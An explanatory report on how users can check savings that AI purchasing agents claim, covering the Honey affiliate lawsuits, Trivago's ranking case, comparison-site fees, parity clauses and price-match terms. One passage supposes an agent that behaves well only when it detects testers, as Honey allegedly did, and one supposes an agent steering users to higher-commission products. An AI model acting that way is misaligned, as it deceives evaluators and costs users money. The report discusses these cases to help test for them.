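A user can check a saving only if the report gives the reference price, its source, its dates and its terms. For the coffee grinder, those entries could look like this.

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | $79, the cheapest offer from another shop |
| Source | A saved copy of that shop's checkout page |
| Dates | Both prices seen at 9:14 p.m. on 24 November 2026 |
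| Terms | Same model, new, with delivery and tax, no coupon or membership |
| Result | Paid $80, or $1 more than the reference |

If the reference price comes from a price history, the source should include the tracker and the price series, and the dates should cover the whole period. "Typical price $88" is impossible to check, but anyone with access to the data can recalculate "median of Keepa's featured-offer price, 26 August to 23 November".

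The agent's maker should choose the type of reference price before the purchase and use it in every report. Otherwise it could compare one purchase with the list price, another with a rival's price and a third with last month's average, and show a saving each time. If the maker reports an average saving across many purchases, it should also state how many requests ended without a purchase.

A report like this will sometimes make the agent look bad. If the agent saw the $79 offer before paying $80, it would have to explain why it turned that offer down, for example because the cheaper grinder would have arrived two weeks later.

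## What did the PayPal Honey dispute show about savings tools paid by commission?

Honey is a free browser extension that offers to find coupon codes at checkout. It had about 30,000 partner shops when PayPal bought it for $4 billion in 2020, according to *Orrick Secures Dismissal of Class Action Against PayPal Over Subsidiary’s Marketing Claims* (Black, 2026). Like many price comparison sites, it earns commissions from shops.

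Since December 2024, online creators have accused Honey of taking commissions that shops owed them. Shoppers have accused it of promising the best coupons while letting shops hold better ones back. Only the shoppers' complaint is about price. No court has decided whether either accusation is true.

### How last-click commission works

Shops pay commissions to reviewers, YouTubers and other "affiliates" who send them buyers. Companies called affiliate networks supply the contracts and pass on the money. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) explains how shops decide whom to pay. When a shopper clicks an affiliate's link, the shop's website stores the affiliate's ID from the link in a cookie in the shopper's browser. At checkout, the shop credits the affiliate whose ID is in the cookie. Clicking another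 affiliate's link replaces the ID, so the affiliate whose link the shopper clicked last before buying gets the whole commission.

An extension has a great advantage under this system because it can act at the checkout, after everyone else has. For example, a reviewer might recommend $129 headphones on which the shop pays a 5% commission.

| What happens | Whose ID is in the cookie |
|---|---|
| The shopper clicks the link in the review | The reviewer's |
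| The shopper puts the headphones in the cart and goes to the checkout | The reviewer's |
| The shopper clicks the extension's pop-up, and the extension loads its own link to the shop | The extension's |
| The shopper pays $129 | The extension's, so its owner gets the $6.45 |

Affiliate networks and shops have had "stand-down" rules since 2002, according to Ben Edelman in *Honey's Dieselgate*. Under these rules, an extension must not show its own link if another affiliate has already sent the shopper to the shop. Edelman is chief scientist at VPT, a consultancy that looks for advertising fraud.

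### What Honey's critics allege

The dispute began when MegaLag, a YouTuber from New Zealand, posted a video accusing Honey of replacing creators' affiliate IDs with its own. The video had over 6 million views in two days, as Smith (2024) reported in *Honey, the popular browser extension promoted by MrBeast*. Creators sued PayPal before the end of the month.

The creators' best evidence is a pair of test purchases. Their expert clicked one creator's link to Dell and bought something without using Honey, and the creator received a commission. The expert then repeated the purchase but clicked on Honey's pop-up. Honey's ID replaced the creator's, and the creator received nothing.

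This shows how a creator can lose a commission, but not how often it happens. For the other ten creators in the case, the complaint relies on a statistical simulation, which gives a 100% likelihood that Honey diverted commissions from them too. That likelihood could be close to 100% even if Honey diverted only a small share of their commissions. For example, if each of a creator's 1,000 sales had a 1% chance of having its ID replaced, the chance that the creator lost no commission would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

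PayPal replies that any loss comes from the last-click system, which it doesn't control, and that some of the shops' contracts allow software to earn commissions. It also argues that many of the purchases wouldn't have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. That is a reasonable argument that the loss was smaller, because a creator earns nothing from a shopper who abandons the cart.

According to the creators' *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), Honey also took the credit when it had done nothing for the shopper, and continued to do so until at least December 2024. Closing the pop-up allegedly made Honey open a hidden tab for a few seconds, which the shop's system counted as a referral. PayPal argues that users give the extension broad permissions when they install it, and that these don't distinguish between cookies. This may be a defence to a computer fraud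 claim, but it doesn't explain what Honey did to earn the money.

The claim about coupons comes from shoppers in Britain and the United States. The British shoppers say that Honey's agreements with its partner shops let the shops decide which codes to add or remove. They also read an FAQ page for shops as saying that the codes needn't give the lowest available prices. According to the National Law Review's *Honey, Where’s the Harm?*, they alleged that Honey got its codes from affiliate networks, a website and its own users rather than by searching the internet. The American shoppers say that Honey favours its partners' codes and gives users "inferior discounts, or no discounts at all" (quoted by Goldman, 2026, in *If You Don’t Keep Good Records, Don’t Be Surprised*).

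If the shoppers are right about these agreements, Honey couldn't honestly promise the best code on the internet. But the agreements don't show how often a better code existed or how much it would have saved. PayPal won the British case on other grounds and didn't respond to Black's request for comment on it.

In late 2025, Edelman and MegaLag also claimed that Honey avoided detection by obeying the stand-down rules when a user looked like someone testing the extension and breaking them for users it classified as ordinary shoppers. Edelman examined the extension's code, its settings and the data it sent back to Honey. He also ran tests in which he changed only one detail about the user. The results were consistent over several days and at several shops.

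Honey answered that the code dated from before PayPal bought the company, no longer had any effect, and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of its traffic. Edelman pointed out in *In Reply to Honey's Response* that the settings had changed between 2022 and 2025, after the purchase, so someone at PayPal must have known about them.

The 0.1% figure could still be accurate for 2025. Edelman says Honey had by then tightened its settings so that it broke the rules mostly for users who had earned unusually large rewards. The 2022 settings were much looser, so the share affected then was probably higher. Edelman's firm sells monitoring of such extensions and benefits from the publicity, but he published the code and settings he relied on, so other specialists can check them.

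### Where the court cases stand

| Case | Who sued | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *In re PayPal Honey Browser Extension Litigation* | Creators | The judge let it proceed in June 2026 |
| *Campbell v. Honey Science* | British shoppers | The judge dismissed it in June 2026, and the shoppers have appealed |
| *White v. PayPal* | American shoppers | Most of it can proceed in court |

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the creators' case in November 2025 because they hadn't shown that their contracts with shops entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). The creators then added the test purchases and terms from those contracts to their complaint, and on 22 June 2026 she allowed all seven of their claims to go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they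 would support a claim, so the ruling isn't a finding against PayPal. The Performance Marketing Association, a trade body, reports a tentative trial date in late 2027.

The allegation about closing the pop-up mattered legally. In March, a New York court had dismissed computer fraud claims against a similar extension, RetailMeNot, because shoppers had to engage with it before it replaced an ID and so gave permission each time. PayPal cited that decision, but Freeman found that the creators' complaint described no such consent, since a shopper who closes a pop-up is refusing the offer.

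Creators sued several other companies, including Microsoft, Klarna and Capital One, over their extensions. Capital One denied liability but agreed to pay about $4 million and change its practices for at least two years, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Virginia district court grants preliminary approval for settlement in influencer lawsuit* (2026).

The British shoppers have done worse than that, as Judge P. Casey Pitts dismissed their case on 15 June 2026 without letting them amend it again. They had asked for Honey's commissions, but he held that they had received some benefit from their purchases and hadn't connected the commissions to what they had lost. The shops had paid the commissions under agreements he considered lawful, according to Mealey's *Judge Dismisses U.K. Citizens’ Class Suit Over Deceptive Online Discount Finder* (2026). He also refused to order Honey to change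 its conduct, because the shoppers hadn't said that they still used the extension or planned to. They had appealed by July, according to MediaPost's *PayPal's Honey Users Want Appeals Court To Revive Lawsuit* (2026).

PayPal tried to move the American shoppers' case to private arbitration, citing the terms that users accept when they join. Judge Pitts mostly refused, so most of the case can proceed in court (Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026)). PayPal had no adequate record of several versions of its sign-up page, and the version from 2016 to 2018 mentioned its "TOS" in tiny light grey letters on white, as Goldman describes. The case was still pending in June.

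### What Google and the affiliate networks changed

Google tightened the Chrome Web Store's rules for extensions in March 2025. An extension may add or replace an affiliate link only if it gives the user a direct and transparent benefit, such as a discount or cashback (Soares, 2025, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Google's policy also requires the extension to disclose its affiliate programme prominently, and the user must take a related action before the extension adds each link, code or cookie. A coupon extension that finds no valid coupon can't add its link (Google's *What is an affiliate ads violation?*). Honey then stopped claiming commissions when it couldn't provide a discount (Affiverse's *The Official Honey Response to Cookie Hijacking*).

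Google's rule addresses the commissions that Honey allegedly took without giving shoppers anything in return, but it does much less about weak coupons. An extension that finds $1 off a $129 pair of headphones has provided a discount, so it can claim its commission even if another code would have taken off $25.

The affiliate networks acted after Edelman published his findings. Rakuten Advertising removed Honey on 12 January 2026, and impact.com found it in breach of its policies later that week, according to AM Navigator's *PayPal Honey and 5 Lessons for Affiliate Program Managers*. The website The CyberSec Guru reports that a third network, Awin, said it had confirmed breaches. These decisions support the creators' claims because the networks administer the rules that Honey allegedly broke. But the networks may have had other reasons to act, since they need to keep creators' trust and creators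 had also sued Rakuten over a shopping extension.

None of these changes requires an extension to find the best code.

### Why a comparison with and without Honey misses the better coupon

Suppose a shop sells the $129 headphones and has two working codes, one for 5% off and one for 20% off, but gives Honey only the 5% code. A user checks the price with Honey switched off and sees $129, then switches it on and pays $122.55. Honey seems to have saved the user $6.45. The 20% code would have brought the price down to $103.20, but comparing the two prices doesn't show the user that they could have saved another $19.35.

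If the shop pays Honey 5% of the sale, both of them earn more from the weaker code.

| | With the 5% code | With the 20% code |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper pays | $122.55 | $103.20 |
| Honey's commission | $6.13 | $5.16 |
| Shop keeps | $116.42 | $98.04 |

The shop gets $18.38 of the extra $19.35 the shopper pays, and Honey gets the other 97 cents. This assumes the shopper buys the headphones either way. A shop that expects to lose the sale at $122.55 has a good reason to let Honey offer the 20% code.

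Whether Honey left this shopper worse off depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who never looks for coupons would have paid $129, so they saved $6.45. Someone who would have found the 20% code paid $19.35 more than they needed to. For a shopper who might have found it, Honey saves money on average only if their chance of finding it was below 25% ($6.45 ÷ $25.80). A promise to find the best code can therefore leave shoppers worse off even when Honey lowers the price, because it gives them a reason to stop searching.

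To detect the loss, a user has to find a code they are eligible to use from a source other than Honey, such as the shop's own page or another coupon site, and try it at the time of purchase.

Checking coupons or prices won't reveal the creators' loss. If Honey takes the reviewer's $6.45 commission, the headphones still cost the shopper $129. The shopper may come out slightly ahead if Honey gives them reward points. Shops might eventually raise prices if they keep paying commissions on sales they would have made anyway, but the test purchases don't measure that.

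### How far this applies to purchasing agents

The coupon problem also applies to an agent whose maker earns commissions from shops. If the agent applies a 5% code when a 20% code is available and reports the saving against the shop's public price, its report, like the test with and without Honey, doesn't show the larger discount the user missed. The user may be less likely to notice because they never visit the shop's website, where a banner might advertise the 20% code. An agent can get a record of accepted and rejected codes from the shop, but that record covers only the codes the agent tried. The agent would also have to save where it looked for codes and whether the shop could exclude any of them.

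An agent could replace a reviewer's ID, as Honey allegedly did. It could also deprive the reviewer of a commission without breaking any rule, by reading the review and then going straight to the shop without clicking the reviewer's link. The user pays the same price in both cases.

Google's new rules would cover an agent that runs as a Chrome extension, but not one that shops from its maker's servers. If the maker earns commissions through affiliate networks, it would still have to follow their contracts.

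Edelman's findings also matter for testing agents. A company that wanted its agent to behave well only when tested would probably look for new accounts, because researchers tend to use them. Testers should therefore repeat some purchases through the accounts of long-standing users who have agreed to help.

The comparison with Honey is weakest when the agent also chooses the product. A shopper using Honey has already chosen the headphones and the shop, so the extension can affect only the discount and who gets the commission. An agent may choose the headphones too. Suppose two models both cost $129, and the shop pays the agent's maker 3% on one and 10% on the other. The maker earns $3.87 on the first and $12.90 on the second, so it has a $9.03 incentive to favor the second, even if the first would suit the user better. If both models cost $129 at every shop and no better coupon is available,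 a price check would find nothing wrong with either purchase.

The Honey cases contain no evidence that commissions influence which product an agent recommends, because Honey didn't choose products for shoppers. To test for that influence, someone would have to change the commission on a product while keeping its price and description the same, and see whether the agent recommended it more often. The agent's maker could easily run that test, but an outsider would need the maker's cooperation or a shop willing to vary the commission it pays.

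## Who pays for the comparison sites that supply the benchmark?

A user who suspects that commissions swayed an agent can look up the same product on a price comparison site such as Idealo or PriceRunner. But sellers pay for most of these sites too. The user takes the lowest price on the page as the benchmark, but the site may have left out a cheaper one or put it where few people look.

### How payment can distort a comparison

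Comparison sites have three main ways to earn money from sellers, and many combine them.

| What the seller pays for | When the site earns | What the site is tempted to promote |
|---|---|---|
| A click | The shopper follows a link, even if they buy nothing | Sellers that pay the most per click |
| A sale | The shopper buys, as with CamelCamelCamel's commissions | Expensive products and high commissions |
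| A position | The offer appears in a spot the seller has paid for | Whoever pays for the best spot |

Suppose four shops sell the same headphones on the same terms, and a comparison site charges by the click.

| Shop | Price | Fee per click |
|---|---|---|
| A | $118 | None |
| B | $122 | $0.30 |
| C | $124 | $0.50 |
| D | $129 | $1.10 |

The site leaves out Shop A because Shop A pays it nothing. It lists the others by fee, so Shop D comes first, and marks Shop D's offer "best deal". If an agent bought from Shop C for $124, it seems to have saved $5 compared with the highlighted offer. But it paid $2 more than the cheapest offer on the page and $6 more than the price at Shop A, the cheapest shop.

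A user can get around a comparison site's ordering and highlighting by sorting by price. A missing shop is a worse problem because nothing on the page shows that the shop exists.

A site that highlights Shop D will lose some clicks but may still earn more. If 30 of every 100 visitors would click on a highlighted offer from Shop B, and only 20 on one from Shop D, the site earns $9 by highlighting Shop B and $22 by highlighting Shop D.

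### What Trivago's algorithm did

A court case against Trivago, a German hotel comparison site, produced unusually detailed evidence of this kind of highlighting. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued over Trivago's Australian website, and the case covered December 2016 to September 2019. For part of that time, Trivago promised "the ideal hotel for the best price" in its television adverts.

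For each hotel, Trivago's website showed one offer in large green type, three more in smaller type, and the rest behind a "More Deals" button. Booking sites bid the amount they would pay Trivago per click, and Trivago hid any offer whose bid was below a minimum. Its algorithm then scored every offer and put the highest scorer in green. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, lists about a dozen inputs to the algorithm, of which the room price and the bid mattered most.

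The two computer scientists who gave evidence disagreed mainly about how much each of these mattered. They used the same data, from four cities on three dates.

| Influence on which offer appeared in green | ACCC's expert | Trivago's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per click | 53–59% | 34–45% |
| Room price | About 1% | 46–60% |

The experts got such different figures because they answered different questions. The ACCC's expert looked at what separated the winning offers from the losing ones. Most offers for a room had similar prices, so the fee usually made the difference. Trivago's expert changed the prices and fees in the data and recalculated the winners. An offer would often have lost its green spot after a big price increase, so by this method price mattered a great deal.

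Suppose two sites offer the same room, one at $200 and the other at $201. The $1 difference hardly affects the scores, so the site that pays the higher fee will probably win. If that site raised its price to $260, it would probably lose despite its higher fee. The judge saw no need to choose between the methods, because the fee was a very significant factor even on Trivago's figures.

The experts did agree on how the green price compared with the cheapest one.

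| Green price compared with the cheapest offer | Share of hotel listings |
|---|---|
| The same | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% higher | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% higher | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% higher | 9.4% |
| 10% to 20% higher | 8.6% |
| More than 20% higher | 2.7% |

The green offer was therefore not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings, the figure the ACCC publicized. In nearly half of those cases the difference was 1% or less, or at most $2 on a $200 room. But in about one listing in nine the difference was more than 10%. The comparison also includes cheap offers that Trivago had hidden because their bids were too low, so some visitors couldn't have found the cheapest price even by opening the full list.

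When the green offer wasn't the cheapest, the booking site behind it paid Trivago a higher fee than the site with the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time. Trivago's expert had an innocent explanation. He compared 85 pairs of offers and found that the green ones more often included extras such as free cancellation. He argued that a booking site with a better offer can afford a higher bid because it can expect more bookings per click. That could well happen, but the judge wasn't persuaded, because neither expert knew how the booking sites set their bids. Trivago's expert also hadn't estimated what the extras were worth, and the algorithm didn't take them into account.

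Above the green price, Trivago showed a higher price in red, and for a time crossed it out. The red price was sometimes for a more expensive type of room in the same hotel. If a standard room costs $180 and the crossed-out $260 is for a suite, the apparent saving of $80 is just the difference in price between the two rooms.

Trivago appealed and lost, according to the ACCC's *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*. In April 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million, and the ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million. The penalty judgment, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), includes estimates of the highlighting's effects.

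| Effect over the whole period | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Clicks from Trivago to booking sites | 111 million |
| Clicks on the green offer | 104 million |
| Clicks on a green offer that wasn't the cheapest | 57 million |
| Extra cost to guests, after cancellations | A$30 million |
| Extra click fees for Trivago | A$53–58 million |

About 93% of the clicks went to the green offer, so most visitors seem to have accepted Trivago's choice. About 3% of clicks led to a booking, which suggests around 1.7 million bookings from the 57 million clicks, at an average extra cost of about A$22 before cancellations. Trivago's data didn't record differences such as an included breakfast or a better room, so some of the extra money may have paid for those.

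Trivago gained more than guests lost because booking sites paid for every click, including the 97% that led to no booking. The extra fees it earned also exceeded the penalty, which went to the Australian government rather than to the guests.

### What British regulators found

In September 2017 the CMA, Britain's competition authority, published a mostly favourable study of comparison tools, covering broadband, energy, home insurance, flights and credit cards. The CMA concluded that the tools saved people time and made suppliers compete harder, and it asked sites to explain more clearly how they earned money.

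The CMA's later work on hotels was more critical. In 2019, six hotel sites, including Trivago, promised the CMA they would tell customers when commissions affected the order of results. A user who sees such a notice knows not to treat the top result as a benchmark, but still has to find the cheapest price.

### Google Shopping and the missing comparison sites

A search engine can also make comparison sites harder for users to find. In 2008, Google began giving its own shopping comparison service more prominence in search results, and traffic to rival comparison sites fell. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for this in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

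Comparison firms have since sued Google for their losses. Jeffrey, in *A German court just hit Google with €572 million in damages*, reports two awards from Berlin in November 2025. PriceRunner, which belongs to the payments company Klarna, won a larger award in Sweden in the summer of 2026. The Paypers' *Google to pay Klarna EUR 1.7 bln in antitrust ruling* calls it the largest yet in a Swedish competition case. Dobler (2026), in *Google zahlt Preisvergleich Heureka Schadensersatz*, reports the most recent payment, to the Czech site Heureka.

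| Comparison firm | Claim | Award before interest | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealo | €3.3 billion | €465 million | Google said it would appeal |
| Producto | Not reported | €107 million | Google said it would appeal |
| PriceRunner | About SEK 78 billion, with interest | SEK 14.3 billion (about €1.4 billion) | Both sides have appealed |
| Heureka | Not reported | About €17 million | Google is paying and won't appeal |

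PriceRunner argues that its award covers only 22% of its loss, and it also wants compensation for the years after 2023 (Gräsberg, 2026, *Pricerunner*). Two other firms, Foundem and Connexity, have settled with Google, according to Inside Retail's *Google rivals seek damages after US$1bn EU fine*. Kelkoo in Britain and Moltiply in Italy are still pursuing their claims.

All of this money compensates comparison firms for lost business, and shoppers get none of it. The awards don't measure whether shoppers who used Google's service paid more. Still, a comparison site with few visitors has less to offer shops, so it may list fewer of them, which would make its lowest price a weaker benchmark.

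Google says it fixed the problem in 2017 by letting rival comparison services bid for places in its shopping results. According to Jeffrey, the number taking part has grown from seven to more than 1,500. This has improved rivals' access, but only to advertising space. A rival has to outbid others for a click, which it then resells to a shop, and critics object that Google both runs the auction and bids in it.

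On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million under a newer law, the Digital Markets Act, for still favouring its own services, including shopping and hotels, in its search results. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and credited it with "substantial progress" in the changes it was testing (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected that regulation should improve products, "not make them worse" (Kirkwood, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, 2026).

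### How every site can show the same high price

Even a complete and honest comparison can fail if sellers aren't free to charge different prices. A price parity clause, for example, stops a seller from offering a lower price on another sales channel.

Suppose a shop needs to receive an average of $68 per kettle. It sells some kettles on its own website, where it pays no fee, and others through a marketplace that takes 15% of the price. Without a parity clause it could charge $68 on its own site and $80 on the marketplace, because 85% of $80 is $68. With the clause it has to charge the same price on both:

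price × (1 − 15% × share of kettles sold through the marketplace) = $68

| Share sold through the marketplace | Price on both sites | Overpayment that a comparison finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $73.51 | $0 |
| 90% | $78.61 | $0 |
| 100% | $80.00 | $0 |

Now suppose the marketplace gives each buyer a $2 reward. Since both sites charge the same price, the reward gives buyers a reason to use the marketplace, and as they move there the price on both sites rises to $80. Each buyer then pays $78 after the reward for a kettle that could have cost $68. A buyer who goes back to the shop's own site pays the full $80, because there is no reward there.

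The economists Benjamin Edelman (who later examined Honey's code) and Julian Wright made this argument in a 2015 paper, *Price Coherence and Excessive Intermediation*. They add that competition between marketplaces can make matters worse, because marketplaces that can't win buyers with lower prices offer bigger rewards instead and charge sellers more to pay for them.

The paper is theoretical, and marketplaces have a serious answer. Without a parity clause, people could use the marketplace to find and compare kettles, then buy from the shop's own site for $68. The marketplace would earn nothing from those sales and might close if enough people did this. Some buyers would also pay $10 more for faster delivery and easy returns. The parity clause is harmful when the fee is larger than what these services are worth to the buyers who end up paying for them.

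The harm is difficult to measure. In 2020 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the comparison site ComparetheMarket £17.9 million for contract clauses that stopped home insurers from offering lower prices on rival sites. A tribunal overturned the decision in 2022 because it found that the CMA hadn't proved the clauses affected competition. Proving that requires establishing what insurers would have charged without the clauses, and no comparison site has a record of that.

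### The cases against Amazon

Amazon dropped its explicit parity clause for American sellers in 2019. California sued it in 2022, and the FTC and a group of states followed in 2023. Both cases allege that Amazon still achieves much the same result by penalizing sellers whose products are cheaper elsewhere. For example, a seller can lose the featured offer and, as a result, most of its sales on Amazon.

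Suppose a seller in that position charges $80 for a kettle on Amazon and $72 on its own site, where its costs are lower. It can cut the Amazon price to $72 or raise the price on its own site to $80, which leaves shoppers worse off. The FTC and California argue that sellers often raise the price elsewhere because Amazon's fees leave them little room to cut the Amazon price.

Amazon replies that sellers set their own prices, and that a shop shouldn't have to promote an offer when its customers could find a lower price elsewhere. It argues that the FTC would force it to feature higher prices. This defence of the policy is reasonable for any one purchase, since a customer who presses the main button probably wants a competitive price. But the defence doesn't address the claim about prices at other shops, which depends on how sellers respond to the policy.

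At the start of 2026, the courts had scheduled California's trial for January 2027 and the FTC's for February 2027. If the allegations are right, a user who compares an agent's $80 purchase on Amazon with the seller's own site will find $80 there too. The remainder will be zero, which is a fair result for the agent because the seller never offered a lower price.

### When an assistant is the comparison site

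AI assistants now do much of what comparison sites do, and their makers have published some promises about payment and ranking that are worth reading closely.

OpenAI promised that merchants' fees didn't affect product results in Instant Checkout, a feature it has since ended. The promise didn't cover the choice of shop. According to the launch announcement, when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT considered factors including price, availability and whether the shop had enabled Instant Checkout. A shop that paid the fee could therefore have an advantage over one that didn't, even if the fee had no influence on which product ChatGPT recommended. The distinction between choosing a product and choosing a shop applies to any assistant.

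OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised to label them and keep them from influencing the answers. Microsoft's Copilot also carries labelled ads. Users can see from the labels which offers are paid for, but not how the assistant ranked the others.

Perplexity, an AI search company, described its product recommendations as unbiased and unsponsored when it launched its shopping feature in November 2024. It also told shops that sending it their product data would improve their chances of being recommended. Sending the data is free, but a small shop that doesn't send it may be missing from the results, like Shop A in the headphone example.

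Google lets shops list products for free as well as advertise them, and its Direct Offers add discounts that retailers supply. The European Commission and Google are still discussing how the July decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written parts of Google's search. Until they settle this, European users can't assume that the rules on equal treatment already work there.

These are the companies' own accounts of their systems. In the Trivago case, the court learned much more once experts had access to the data and the algorithm. Nobody has yet published a comparable analysis of an assistant's shopping results.

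An assistant and a comparison site may also use the same data. PriceRunner's data powers Klarna's Shopping Search inside ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *KLAR Stock On Track To Hit February Highs*. If an agent found a kettle through that service and the user then checked the price on PriceRunner, the two prices would agree, but this would do very little to show whether a shop missing from PriceRunner's data sold the kettle for less.

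### The case for commissions

Defenders of comparison sites point out that commissions pay for tools that shoppers use for free. They add that sites have a reason to be thorough, because shoppers will leave if they keep finding lower prices elsewhere.

The argument works best when every seller pays the same fee. In the headphone example, if every shop paid 50 cents per click, Shop B's offer would bring in $15 per 100 visitors and Shop D's only $10, so the site would earn more by highlighting the cheaper one. With unequal fees, highlighting the dearer offer pays whenever

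dearer shop's fee ÷ cheaper shop's fee > clicks on the cheaper offer ÷ clicks on the dearer offer

Shop D pays almost four times as much as Shop B, and Shop B's offer attracts only one and a half times as many clicks, so the site promotes Shop D. It might not do this if enough visitors noticed and never returned. Visitors could notice by checking another site, and the CMA's 2017 study found that most users of comparison sites looked at more than one when shopping around. But a 3% difference on a hotel room is easy to miss, and a second site can't reveal a cheaper shop that it also leaves out.

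Wide coverage also benefits a comparison site only up to a point. The site gains from adding another shop that pays, because more visitors will find something they want. But if it adds a cheaper shop that pays nothing, that shop draws clicks away from the ones that do pay. The value of wide coverage is therefore a good reason to expect a site to list paying sellers, but a weak reason to expect it to list the rest.

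Fees pay for the tool, but Trivago spent most of its Australian revenue on attracting visitors rather than comparing prices. From 2017 to 2019 it earned A$206.8 million in Australia and spent A$157.1 million of that, or 76%, on advertising. Its Australian profit was only about A$6.7 million.

### Who else could pay?

Shoppers can pay for the comparison themselves. Keepa sells subscriptions, and consumer groups such as Which? and Consumer Reports charge their members. A site funded by subscriptions has no need to hide shops that don't pay it. However, it still has to collect the prices, and few people will pay a monthly fee to check what a kettle costs. Keepa's charts cover only Amazon, and the consumer groups test a limited range of products.

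Governments run some comparison sites too. The Australian Energy Regulator's Energy Made Easy takes no commissions, and energy companies have to submit the plans they offer to the public. In Germany, petrol stations must report every price change to the competition authority, which passes the data to comparison apps. Requiring sellers by law to report solves the problem of missing sellers. This is practical for energy plans and petrol because they are standard products with a known list of sellers, unlike headphones or hotel rooms.

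Public price lists can also help sellers watch each other. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each firm could now see when a rival gave a discount and match it. A builder comparing prices on that list would have found them higher and closer together than before.

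## Can price matching and price protection get the money back?

A user who finds a lower price after an agent has bought something can sometimes recover the difference. Shops, hotels, card companies and Google run schemes that promise to pay it. But the schemes define a lower price narrowly, so many offers found in a price check don't qualify.

### Five kinds of scheme

In a rival match, a shop lowers its price at the time of sale to match a competitor's. In a price adjustment, the shop refunds the difference if it cuts its own price soon after the sale. Some credit cards include price protection, under which the card company pays if a shop advertises the same product for less within a set period. Under a best-price guarantee, a hotel or booking site matches a lower rate for the same stay on another site. Google's flight price guarantee pays the traveller if a fare falls before departure.

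Not all of these policies cover an agent's mistakes. A price adjustment refunds the difference when a shop lowers its price after the purchase, and a later price cut usually doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong. If the agent overlooked a cheaper shop, the natural remedy would be to have the seller match that shop's price, but Best Buy's *Price Match Guarantee* covers rivals' prices only at the time of sale. A user who checks the next day is too late, so the agent would have to find the lower price and ask for the match before it pays.

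Matching competitors' prices is also getting rarer. Target stopped matching Amazon and Walmart on 28 July 2025, saying its customers "overwhelmingly price match Target and not other retailers", according to Axios' *Target drops competitor price matching starting Monday* (2025). Walmart matches prices only between its own stores and website, at the manager's discretion.

### What the schemes require

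The terms below come from the companies' own pages, except Target's, which come from Fox Business' *Target drops popular perk for shoppers*.

| Scheme | Window | Main exclusions | Proof | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Buy, rival match | At the time of sale | Marketplace sellers, members' prices, coupons, bundles, Black Friday prices | A live ad or web page | One match per identical item |
| Best Buy, price adjustment | The return period | Marketplace sellers, members' prices, coupons, bundles | Best Buy's own lower price | The difference |
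| Target, price adjustment | 14 days | Other retailers' prices | Target's own lower price | The difference |
| Dell, price adjustment | 30 days | Other shops' prices, which Dell handles separately | A lower price on Dell.com | The difference |
| Capital One World Elite Mastercard | 120 days | Coupons, auctions, tickets, used goods, differences in tax or shipping | A dated ad with the shop, model and price, plus the receipt and card statement | $250 a claim, four claims a year |
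| Hilton, best-price guarantee | 24 hours after booking | Member and app-only prices, a different room or cancellation terms | A price that is still bookable when Hilton reviews the claim | The lower rate plus 25% off, one claim per booking |
| Google, flight guarantee | Until departure | Fares without a guarantee badge, other booking sites, changed or cancelled trips | Google's own price record and the booking's confirmation number | $500 a year, for differences of at least $5 |

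Best Buy's return period is 15 days, or 60 for paying members, according to Groupon's *Your Guide to Best Buy’s Price Match Policy*. Best Buy does not match rivals' prices over Black Friday, from the Thursday before Thanksgiving to the Monday after it (19 to 30 November this year), when a shopper is most likely to find a lower price elsewhere.

Google offers its guarantee only on fares it expects not to fall, so the guarantee should rarely pay out, and it doesn't cover the fares a traveller has most reason to worry about.

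### Following a claim through

Suppose an agent buys headphones for $129 from a shop with Best Buy's terms, and a week later the user finds the same model at six lower prices.

| Lower price | Would the shop refund the difference? |
|---|---|
| $115 for the shop's paying members | No, because the price isn't open to everyone |
| $112 at a rival chain | No, because the shop matches rivals only at the time of sale |
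| $109 on the shop's public page | Yes, on request |
| $105 from another seller on the shop's website | No, because that is a marketplace price |
| $103 with a coupon | No |
| $99 in a personal offer inside an AI assistant | No, because other customers can't get it |

The user can claim $20. If the headphones were bought with the Capital One card, its price protection might instead pay $17 based on the $112 offer. The card benefit covers only what the shop doesn't refund, so the user can't collect both.

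The restriction to public prices protects the shop from matching every discount a rival sends to a single customer. It also means these schemes rarely help with personalized pricing. A user who paid $69 for a kettle has no claim if the $64 price appeared only in his sister's account, because that price was private. If the shop's signed-out page showed $64, he would have a much better case.

A claim can fail for lack of proof even when the price qualifies. Best Buy requires the lower price to be on a live page, and Hilton rejects a claim if the rate is no longer available when it checks, so a copy the agent saved at the time of purchase may not be enough. Capital One accepts a dated copy of an online advertisement, but only if it shows the model number and the merchant's web address and customer service number, none of which appear in a line on a Keepa chart.

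The way an agent buys can also invalidate a claim. Hilton requires the name and email address on the claim to match those on the reservation, so a claim could fail if the agent booked with its own email address. Capital One excludes purchases from a website "whose primary purpose is not the sale of the item", and an insurer might try to apply that exclusion to an order placed inside a chat. Google pays only travellers who were signed in when they chose a fare with the guarantee badge, so the guarantee would not cover the same ticket if an agent went straight to the airline.

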